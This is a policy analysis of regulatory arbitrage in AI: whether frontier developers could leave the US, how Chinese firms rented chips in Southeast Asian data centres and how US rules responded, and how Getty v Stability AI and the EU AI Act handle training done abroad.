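Leaving the United States would be much harder than leaving Colorado. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published in 2026 by Redwood Research, a Californian organisation that works on AI safety, explains why a company would struggle to escape the US government's power altogether. The company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including its model files, and the president could block most of this without asking Congress.

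The Export Administration Regulations, the main US rules on exporting sensitive civilian goods, cover advanced AI chips, and taking chips out of the country counts as an export even if a company is moving its own property. The government has used these regulations to cut off supplies to the Chinese company Huawei.

A second law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest if he finds an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A relocating company could hardly avoid such transactions when renting buildings, paying staff and opening bank accounts in its new country. Breaking either set of rules is a crime.

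Redwood Research also thinks a secret departure is practically impossible. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, while a frontier developer would have to move millions. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the move. Any American bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would face penalties too.

The company could instead abandon its hardware and start again abroad. It would need new chips, and the US government could threaten any manufacturer that relies on American equipment or software. Renting them would be difficult because Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States. Any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in America would have to turn the company away. Redwood Research concludes that a company would lose its competitive position by leaving unless it was already extremely far ahead.

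### Weak points in the argument

The argument is about a complete break with the United States. A company would face far fewer obstacles if it moved its legal headquarters to Europe and kept renting American data centres. The move might change its tax bill and the company law that applies to it, but US officials could still cut off its access to computing power.

The emergency powers have limits too. American courts have ruled against the tariffs that Trump imposed under them. Redwood Research counters that tariffs are taxes, whereas a freeze or a ban is the kind of restriction the act was written for. But the act exempts "informational materials", and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 to block parts of Trump's order against TikTok. A company could argue that a model file is information as well, though the exemption would not help it move chips.

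The US government's willingness to stop a departure is harder to judge. In July 2025 the White House called American dominance in AI a "national security imperative", and Redwood Research expects officials, Congress and the public to support stopping a company from leaving. Yet the administration has been relaxed about selling advanced chips abroad. Redwood Research answers that chip sales leave profits and jobs in the United States, and that officials can tighten the rules later but could not easily bring back a company that had gone. That argument is persuasive if a company leaves in defiance of the president, but less so if he favours the company or the move is part of a bargain with an ally.

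US controls are weakest against gradual moves. Redwood Research expects that these would also provoke a backlash, but most of the steps would look like ordinary business, such as opening an office in London or a data centre in the Gulf. The Biden administration made a rule requiring companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States, but the government has since withdrawn it. Companies also replace their chips every few years, so instead of shipping millions of old chips abroad, a company could install new ones there if it obtained export licences. Over a decade, it might shift much of its work out of the country this way. US officials could still put pressure on it through its banks, shareholders and chip suppliers.

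Redwood Research acknowledges that the measures would probably not stop people from leaving either. For example, former researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral, though its models are still less capable than the leading ones.

### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether inside or outside the United States. The company switched off both models for every customer that evening to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic called the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

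The government did not publish the order. The Commerce Department most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The law allows officials to tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but never one this broad. On 30 June the commerce secretary told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The suspension had lasted 18 days.

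The episode supports Redwood Research's main conclusion but corrects one detail. Redwood Research wrote that taking a company's intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but before June no export control applied to these two models. The government imposed one with a single letter, without a new law or a hearing, and a company known to be planning a move could expect the same. Because sharing a controlled model with a foreign colleague counts as an export even in San Francisco, the company could not have planned the move with its own foreign staff.

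The Anthropic case is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company actually left, because Anthropic wanted to stay and obeyed the order at once. No court ruled on the order before the government withdrew it. CounterPunch argues that it violated the First Amendment, because federal courts held in the 1990s that computer code is speech. But one of those rulings came from an appeals court that later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, so the precedent is shakier than CounterPunch suggests. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who noted that earlier limits on exporting software, including encryption, had generally failed. But a frontier model needs a data centre, which officials can find, whereas an encryption program runs on any computer.

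Heavy use of these powers may also make people want to leave. According to Kahn, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would send Chinese-born researchers home and make investors doubt American AI companies. An opinion article in Observer (2026) argues that companies care more about predictability than leniency, since they can plan around a strict law but not around a power that officials may use suddenly. If so, the AI Act could help Europe attract developers. Austria has been trying to bring leading laboratories to the EU. Toma (2026), in *You Can’t Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, doubts that regulation alone can make up for the loss of American compute. No frontier developer has yet moved to Europe for more predictable rules.

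### When leaving would pay

Even if no government stood in the way, a company would have to decide whether leaving was worth the money. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic was on track for almost $20 billion in annual revenue.

Suppose a company earns $2 billion of its $20 billion annual revenue in a market that introduces strict AI rules. Half of its revenue is profit, so that market contributes $1 billion a year. If complying with the rules costs $100 million a year, leaving the market would make the company $900 million a year worse off. Leaving would save money only if compliance cost more than $1 billion a year, or if the market supplied less than 1 percent of the company's revenue.

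Moving makes more sense if the rules apply only where a company trains its models, because it can then move the training and keep all its customers. Suppose the move costs $2 billion, or $200 million a year over ten years, ignoring interest. Moving to save $100 million a year would still lose money, but it would pay off if compliance cost more than $200 million a year. Renting compute abroad, as Chinese companies do in Southeast Asia, can cost much less than moving, so it could be worth doing to avoid a much cheaper rule.

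Delays, bans and retaliation also affect whether a company would gain by moving. According to Abiri, Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they completed a security assessment. If delays caused by a training rule cost the invented company 5 percent of its revenue, it would lose $500 million in profit a year and would gain by moving. A rule that banned its most capable models could cost far more. But a government might retaliate against the company for moving. If officials stopped all of its sales for 18 days, it would lose about $490 million in profit, nearly five years' worth of compliance costs.

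Given these numbers, a large company is unlikely to give up a major market to avoid paperwork and testing. Long delays or outright bans on training give it a stronger reason to move, and governments would want those measures for the most dangerous systems.

### How the threat weakens rules

A company can benefit from threatening to leave even if it never moves. Abiri treats warnings about relocation as part of what he calls the "low drag" assumption, that oversight slows AI development enough to matter. Its supporters say regulation costs money, delays products and drives away talent and capital. Legislators who believe this may weaken a law before any company has left.

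Britain's government delayed an AI bill, partly because ministers worried that strict rules would discourage investment. Abiri treats this as a reasonable concern about badly written rules. He also accepts that regulation can be expensive, citing estimates that the US financial reforms after the 2008 crisis raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

He replies that good design matters more than the amount of regulation. Britain's financial regulator lets companies try out new products under its supervision, and companies in the scheme received approval about 40 percent faster and raised about 15 percent more funding. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress introduced fees and deadlines. He also cites Anu Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on shallow capital markets,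 harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration, and much less on its digital rules.

Most of this evidence comes from other industries. Companies that enter a supervised trial may have been more promising to begin with, and the survey in which investors asked for clear rules was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies. None of the evidence measures how many AI companies moved because of a rule. But it does show that regulation need not slow an industry down, which casts doubt on the claim that any oversight will drive AI abroad.

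If Redwood Research is right, members of Congress can largely ignore a frontier developer that threatens to take its whole business out of the country. They should take more seriously the possibility that it will build its next data centre elsewhere. Smaller countries and American states can't stop a company from leaving, so rules on sales will serve them better than rules on training.

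## Chinese companies training models in Southeast Asian data centres

Since 2022 the United States has blocked sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting time on American chips in neighbouring countries, while keeping their engineers and headquarters in China. This is the best documented case of AI training moving across a border because of a rule.

### What the companies rented

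By November 2025 Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training models in Southeast Asia, according to Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Semafor identified the chips as Nvidia's H20, a weaker design for the Chinese market that the US government had banned from sale there in April. Singapore and Malaysia were the main locations. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, Alibaba's cloud division has six data centres in Malaysia, three of them in the southern state of Johor, where ByteDance also uses capacity.

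*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained AI for finance and science on a rented cluster in Indonesia with about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer and much faster generation. The deal covered 32 server racks and cost about $100 million, according to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese client.

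In December 2025 Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made a much larger deal, agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. Japan is a rich country with a capable government, but no Japanese or American rule prohibited the deal.

In March 2025 four engineers from a Chinese company flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives, 15 in each engineer's suitcase, the Wall Street Journal reported that June. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the engineers planned to build a model there and take it home. A gigabit connection could have carried the data in about a week, so the company may have used suitcases to avoid notice.

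Tan argues that INF Tech's chips were enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A rough calculation suggests a smaller gap. A B200 has a peak speed of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, INF Tech's 2,300 chips would need about eight weeks to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 18 months to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Tencent's 15,000 chips could reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold in about three months.

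### Why the ban did not cover renting

US export controls apply to items such as chips, servers, software and technical information. A supplier may need a licence to send an item abroad, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Before November 2026, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally import advanced chips without a licence.

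Once the operator had installed the chips, a customer in Shanghai could upload its data over the internet, train a model and download it, while the chips stayed in the data centre. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that a company renting out computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Cloud companies had relied on that understanding for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

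BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 by requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the text did not specify whether sending a chip to Malaysia so that a Chinese company could rent it counted as sending it "for" that company. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have put some limits on such rentals, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

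### Were the deals lawful?

Tan wrote in May 2026 that these rentals were "perfectly legal" under US law, even in data centres inside the United States. Six months later, BIS announced that the 2023 rule had always required a licence when a Chinese company was the only or main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. BIS also asked companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves.

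On that reading, the INF Tech deal looks the most legally exposed, because the operator bought the chips with a particular Chinese client in mind. If INF Tech took more than half of the data centre's computing power, the supplier should have obtained a licence. The same question arises for Tencent's deal in Japan. Alibaba's and ByteDance's rentals were less exposed wherever each company was one of many customers. The duty to obtain the licence falls on whoever supplies the chips, not on the customer who rents them, and a supplier could reasonably have relied on the agency's older advice. All four companies' rentals are probably best described as lawful under the rules as the government then applied them.

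In mid-2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance confirming that chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers regarded the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

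Malaysia is also a route for smuggling chips into China, which is plainly illegal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Chinese companies that rent chips in data centres abroad don't have to get hardware past customs.

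### How much of China's computing power is abroad

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity abroad would supply about 24 percent of China's computing power by the end of the year and 31 percent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of that rented capacity was in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the same forecast in numbers of chips. Rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used chip from 2022, to 2.8 million, out of a total of 8.8 million for China.

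These estimates are rough. In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put the rented share at about a fifth. ChinaTalk had estimated more than a third in April, using an earlier model. But the November paper also calculated that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, because they are much larger than the clusters Chinese companies build from domestic chips.

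ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, which suggests that four Chinese laboratories trained six leading models on Blackwell chips. Chinese companies cannot legally buy those chips, so they must have rented or smuggled them. Rented compute was therefore probably important to China's best models, though DePue's method cannot distinguish it from smuggled hardware.

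### The Remote Access Security Act

The US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their shipment. BIS could then require licences for cloud services and punish providers that broke the rules. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors in the Senate, but it had not passed there by mid-November. If the Senate does not act before the new Congress meets in January, the bill will expire and would have to be reintroduced in the House.

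Tan gives arguments for and against the bill. Supporters say it makes no sense to ban the sale of a chip while letting anyone use it over the internet, especially when the same chips are used in military projects. Opponents worry that China would retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports after the US extended its controls to subsidiaries. They also argue that Washington can use the measure only once, so it should wait until Chinese AI becomes more threatening. Another objection is that rentals on American-run clouds may let US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing.

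The last objection is weaker for Southeast Asia than it sounds. Tan thinks Chinese companies prefer data centres in other countries because the US government can collect less intelligence there.

Some restrictions came without the bill. The day after the House vote, BIS said it would consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), requires the Chinese buyers to screen their customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that Nvidia later told customers it would not sell to companies that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms.

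### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. It took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if they know that the centre gives or will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also covers companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo.

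BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,832 and a B200 scores 36,000, so 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed the limit. INF Tech's racks come to nearly seven times the limit and Tencent's chips to 45 times. At the speed assumed above, 334 B200s would need about ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects companies far too small to train a frontier model, though it exempts those that rent only to run "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or posts for users.

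Suppliers must find out who a data centre's clients are by collecting the records of its own checks on them, including whether any has a Chinese owner. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. The duty continues after delivery, because an operator that later starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit needs a licence for the change of use. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to obtain one. This is awkward for them because, as Tan notes, Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years.

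The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chip sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use it, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report shipments monthly. Commerce said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions and blacklisting, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is an explicit threat against regulatory havens, though it targets them for helping China get compute rather than for lacking safety rules. The United Arab Emirates is not on the list, having obtained licence-free imports for its government and some companies under a separate agreement.

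The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because a chip installed in Virginia was never exported. ChinaTalk expects the government to fix this gap. The Remote Access Security Act would close it by law, which is one reason Tan favours dealing with American and foreign data centres together.

The rule could also be challenged in court. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, and WilmerHale doubts that the agency has clear authority for everything in the rule. It is also uncertain whether BIS is willing to enforce the rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting after critics accused the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of stalling a crackdown on diverted chips.

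Chinese companies took the rule seriously anyway. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reported that bankers began to reconsider a loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips and rent them to ByteDance. Industry insiders told the paper that some Chinese firms were already looking for data centres in the US and Europe, through local companies with no obvious ties to China.

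### Malaysia's position

Malaysia had 117 data centres by November 2026. Data centres and cloud projects made up 35 percent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of the year, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Chinese demand was part of what attracted investors, and no Malaysian law forbade operators to serve Chinese customers.

Malaysia's government had already acted on smuggling. In July 2025 the trade ministry announced that companies would need a permit to export US-made high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates similar requirements to July 2026, so the ministry may have tightened the rules. The permit requirement, like the original American ban, does not restrict customers who use the chips in Malaysia.

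After the US rule of November 2026 took effect, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged that his ministry had no details of data centres' Chinese customers. Operators did not have to disclose them, and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Some operators may not know either, because colocation companies provide the building, power and cooling for other people's servers and have little view of who ultimately uses them. The ministry now plans to make operators declare chips subject to US controls, and a separate data-centre bill should reach parliament in 2027.

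On 24 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over chips allegedly diverted to China, together with six related firms. Malaysia told its data centres not to host or serve them. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" with the American rules, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the new curbs could lower Malaysia's economic growth by 0.19 percentage points in 2027.

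Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has limited this cooperation. On 1 December he told parliament that American companies making chips in Malaysia could accept a condition to export them only to the US. He would not agree to bar Chinese or other foreign companies from investing there and making chips for their own markets (*Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, The Straits Times, 2026). Malaysia wants investment from both powers, and until late 2026 it had little reason to ask what Chinese tenants were doing, so it does not fit the idea of a deliberate shelter very well.

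### Making cloud providers check their customers

A different proposal would base oversight on the danger of the model being trained rather than the customer's nationality. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that companies renting out compute should help governments oversee AI by verifying who their customers are, recording and reporting very large training runs, and cutting off customers who break the rules. Providers would not have to read customers' code or data, because they already know how many chips each customer uses, for how long and in what arrangement. From this they can often estimate the total computation and tell training apart from running a finished model.

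In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalising it.

If only American providers had to make these checks, a customer who wanted to avoid them could rent from a provider in Malaysia or Indonesia. The American providers would lose business, and the government would learn nothing about the customer. Heim and colleagues recognised this problem and said international adoption was key to making the scheme work. Small differences between countries' rules would matter less than one country with large data centres and no checks.

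The November rule offers one way around this. It ties the duty to check customers to American-designed chips, so even a provider in a lax country must comply or risk losing its supply. But the check covers who owns the customer, not what the customer is building. A British or Brazilian company training a dangerous model would pass, and no official would receive a report of the training run.

Customers can also evade either kind of check. Tan lists shell companies that conceal the real owner, networks that disguise a user's location, and training runs split among several data centres. A Chinese company might rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each rental would stay below the limit, but the company would have 3,000 chips, more than INF Tech rented. The rule counts data centres together if they share work as one system, so the company would break it by linking all ten for a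 single run. But each operator would see only its own part, so BIS would have to discover the link, and US government auditors have found that the agency already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

### Would training move to escape a safety rule?

The Chinese cases show that developers can move training abroad within months without moving their staff, despite the distance and the amount of data involved. A developer could avoid a safety rule that covers only domestic training in the same way.

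By training models in Johor, the companies avoided an American limit on their access to chips, but no safety test or audit that they would have faced at home. They remained subject to Chinese law, and any chatbot they offered to the public in mainland China still had to meet the 2023 rules on generative AI services, wherever they had trained it. Beijing did not object to the companies renting computing power abroad and protested when Washington restricted the rentals.

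A government could enforce a safety rule on its own companies more easily than the US could restrict Chinese ones. It could require its companies to test their models wherever they trained them, and check compliance at home, where the engineers and the finished models are. The US had no such authority over Alibaba or Tencent, so it had to rely on controlling their access to chips.

The companies also had an unusually strong motive to train abroad, because they could not legally buy enough good chips in China at any price. That made a $1.2 billion contract worthwhile. A developer facing a few months of safety tests would gain less by moving, unless the rules banned its training runs outright.

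Chinese companies chose countries for their chips, electricity and operators willing to sign a contract, not for weak AI law. Now that Southeast Asia is harder to use, some are considering Europe, despite its strict AI law. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reported that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that the US accuses of using Nvidia chips in Asian data centres, had sought access in Europe. The EU's AI Act might not prevent this, because it exempts research and development.

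Washington was able to act against the training abroad because the data centres depend on American chip designs. Few other governments have comparable leverage, and Washington's could shrink as Chinese developers adopt domestic chips. DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, is training its next flagship model on Huawei chips, according to Hindustan Times' sources. An American licence rule would have much less effect on a data centre full of Huawei chips, but these are in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

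## Getty Images v Stability AI: when the law depends on where a model is trained

Developers train models on huge collections of text and images, much of it under copyright. Copying those works without permission may be illegal in one country and lawful in another, so a developer could choose to train where it is lawful. Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI in London depended partly on where the copying happened.

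Getty licenses photographs and video to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. Stability AI, a company registered in England, is known for Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into images. Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had taken millions of pictures from Getty's websites without consent to train the model. Stability accepted that the training data included at least some of these pictures, and the model sometimes produced images with Getty's watermark.

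### Getty could not prove copying in Britain

UK copyright law covers only copying in the UK, so Getty had to show that some of the copying took place there. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) describes a project spread across several countries. University researchers in Munich and Heidelberg designed the underlying model. LAION, a German non-profit, compiled a list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images with captions. Stability gave the researchers access to a cluster of Amazon servers outside the UK. According to Stability, these servers downloaded the images, stored a copy of each and made temporary copies in the memory of the training chips.

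Getty argued that some copying had probably happened in Britain because Stability was an English company with developers there. *Stability AI defeats Getty Images copyright claims*, by Stability's lawyers at Bird & Bird, points out that this was an inference. Getty tried to add a 28-page statement of detail only seven weeks before the trial, which the judge considered a very late change to the case.

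Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* reports that Stability kept limited records and that the complicated training process made it hard to work out where each step had happened. At the trial in June 2025, Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on cloud servers abroad and that nobody had needed to download the data to Britain. Getty then accepted that it had no evidence of training in the UK and dropped the claim.

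The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, therefore never decided where the training took place or whether training on copyright photographs is legal in Britain. In December 2025 she formally dismissed the claim, but she ordered the record to state that Getty had abandoned it. The High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) explains that she wanted to prevent any later suggestion, "whether in the UK or elsewhere", that the court had ruled on the claim.

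### Is the model itself an illegal copy?

Getty still had a legal argument that could cover training abroad. British law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy", and an item made abroad, such as a pirated DVD, counts as one if making it in Britain would have broken copyright law. Getty argued that this rule covered Stable Diffusion, because training it in Britain would have involved illegal copying and people in Britain could download it.

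The judge accepted part of this argument. She held that an electronic file could be an infringing copy, rejecting Stability's claim that the law covered only physical objects. She also found that there had been many downloads in the UK, perhaps millions, and that Stability was responsible for distributing the later versions.

Getty lost because the judge held that an infringing copy must contain a copy of the work at some point. Both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion's parameters do not store Getty's photographs. The parameters hold patterns learned from the photographs. A court had held in 2004 that a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second it held pirated data, but in the judge's view Stable Diffusion had never held a copy of the photographs.

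Getty's lawyer warned that companies could copy works abroad and import the results. The judge answered that Parliament could not have meant to treat a model as an infringing copy if it was not a copy. Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* says the immediate effect is that a company can import a model it trained abroad into Britain if the parameters store no copies of the works. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes more broadly that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train outside the UK. That is correct while the ruling stands, but another model may store more of its training data. In November 2025 a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised German song lyrics and that this counted as copying.

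The judge let Getty appeal because the question was new and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. No decision had appeared by early December.

Even if Getty wins, a developer could train a model abroad, keep it on foreign servers and sell access to British customers without breaking this rule. Stability ran Stable Diffusion as an online service called DreamStudio, on servers outside the UK. Getty accepted that using this service did not import the model, because the user never received the file. The rule would therefore most affect companies that publish their models for download.

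Getty won part of its separate trade mark claim, which concerned the watermarks. Trade mark law could apply to Stability because the images appeared on British users' screens, wherever the servers were. The model versions involved are no longer in use.

### Japan, Singapore and India

Some countries' copyright laws have exceptions for this kind of copying. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has allowed people to use a work if their purpose is not "to personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments" in it. The article lists data analysis as an example and covers commercial use. It does not apply if the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner". Japan's culture agency advised in 2024 that the exception does not protect developers who train a model to reproduce the creative expression of particular works.

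Section 244 of Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis". The Act defines this to include using a work as an example "to improve the functioning of a computer program", such as training a program to recognise images. Developers must have lawful access to the works and may not use the copies for anything else. Contracts cannot override the exception, so a photo agency cannot use its website's terms to forbid training.

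Both countries have capable governments that adopted these rules openly. They are havens only in that developers can lawfully do there what might be illegal in Europe.

An Indian court has taken a different approach to training abroad. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI for using its reports to train ChatGPT. OpenAI objected that its servers were outside India and pointed to Getty's abandoned claim in London. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court rejected the objection, according to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026). The court described storage on American servers as the last step in a process that began with taking works from India and included answering Indian users. It reasoned that companies could otherwise evade Indian copyright law by moving that step abroad.

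But the court also took the provisional view that storing ANI's articles for training was "fair dealing", an exception in Indian law for purposes such as research. It refused to order OpenAI to stop while the case continues. ANI had shown that Indian law could apply to training abroad, but for now it appears to allow the training.

### Do developers choose a country for its copyright law?

There is little evidence that developers move training abroad to avoid copyright law. Most of Stable Diffusion's training took place in the United States, according to Mondaq, and Getty has sued Stability there too. Training there helped Stability in London but did not keep it out of court. In the internal messages that the High Court of Justice quoted, staff expected copyright complaints and discussed removing watermarks from the data or training only on public-domain images. None of those messages proposed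 moving the training to another country.

OpenAI told the British government that regulatory clarity affects where companies train, but it was lobbying for a copyright exception at the time. Tencent rented computing power in Japan, but its motive was access to American chips. Japan's copyright exception dates from 2019, but American developers have mostly kept training at home.

Developers may have a stronger reason to move if courts start requiring them to buy licences. ANI had offered to license its content to OpenAI for $7.5 million. If a hundred publishers charged the same, the bill would be $750 million, much more than the safety testing cost assumed for the hypothetical company described earlier. That company could justify moving its training once the rules cost it more than $200 million a year. A developer that needed only a few licences would have little reason to move.

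### The EU's answer, applied to one model

The EU's AI Act deals with this problem by attaching duties to the sale of a model. Suppose a Japanese company trains a general-purpose model in Osaka on images from the web, including some by a French photographer whose website carries a machine-readable notice reserving her rights against AI training. The company then sells access to the model in France.

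The copying in Osaka falls under Japanese law. Article 30-4 would probably allow it, and the photographer's notice would not by itself make it illegal.

Her notice would have mattered if the company had trained the model in France. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive lets people copy works for data mining if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, said this exception covers the training of language models in principle. His opinion does not bind the court, and he thought the question hypothetical in the case before him. If he is right, training in France would have infringed her rights, but EU copyright law does not normally apply to copying in Japan.

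Selling access in France puts the model on the EU market, so the AI Act applies even though the company is Japanese. Article 53 requires the company to publish a summary of its training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which must include finding and respecting notices such as the photographer's. The company also needs an authorised representative in the EU. Releasing the model under a free, open-source licence would exempt it from some of the Act's paperwork, but the company would still need the summary and the copyright policy.

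Under Recital 106 the policy has to cover the training in Osaka too, so the company should have left out the photographer's pictures even though Japanese law did not require it. If it ignored her notice, the EU's AI Office could ask for documents and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gives the photographer no right to damages, so to get compensation she would have to bring a copyright claim, for instance over an image that closely reproduced one of hers.

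### Does the recital bind anyone?

Article 53 requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but copyright law applies country by country. The company could argue that nothing it did in Osaka fell under EU copyright law, so its policy complied with that law even though it ignored the notice. Recital 106 supports the opposite view, but it only guides how the article is interpreted. The copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais told MLex that the recital causes more confusion than clarity, because it fits badly with the territorial nature of copyright.

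The AI Office could reply that the EU is setting a condition for selling in Europe, as it does with safety standards for imported toys, and is not treating the copying in Osaka as illegal. This seems the better reading, because the Act expressly covers companies outside the EU, and a copyright policy limited to training inside Europe would do little to govern them. The Court of Justice has not yet settled the question. The case in which Szpunar gave his opinion is the first on generative AI to reach the court.

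A clear answer would still leave ways around the Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and describes three broad strategies. A company can try to stay outside the Act, by keeping its distance from the EU market or by adding a human step so that its product arguably no longer counts as an AI system. It can claim an exemption, such as those for open-source models and scientific research. Or it can arrange its work to fall into a category with lighter duties.

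Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. Companies therefore have reason to obey the Act's wording while looking for gaps in it. This motive is probably stronger for small firms, since €400,000 is trivial for a frontier developer.

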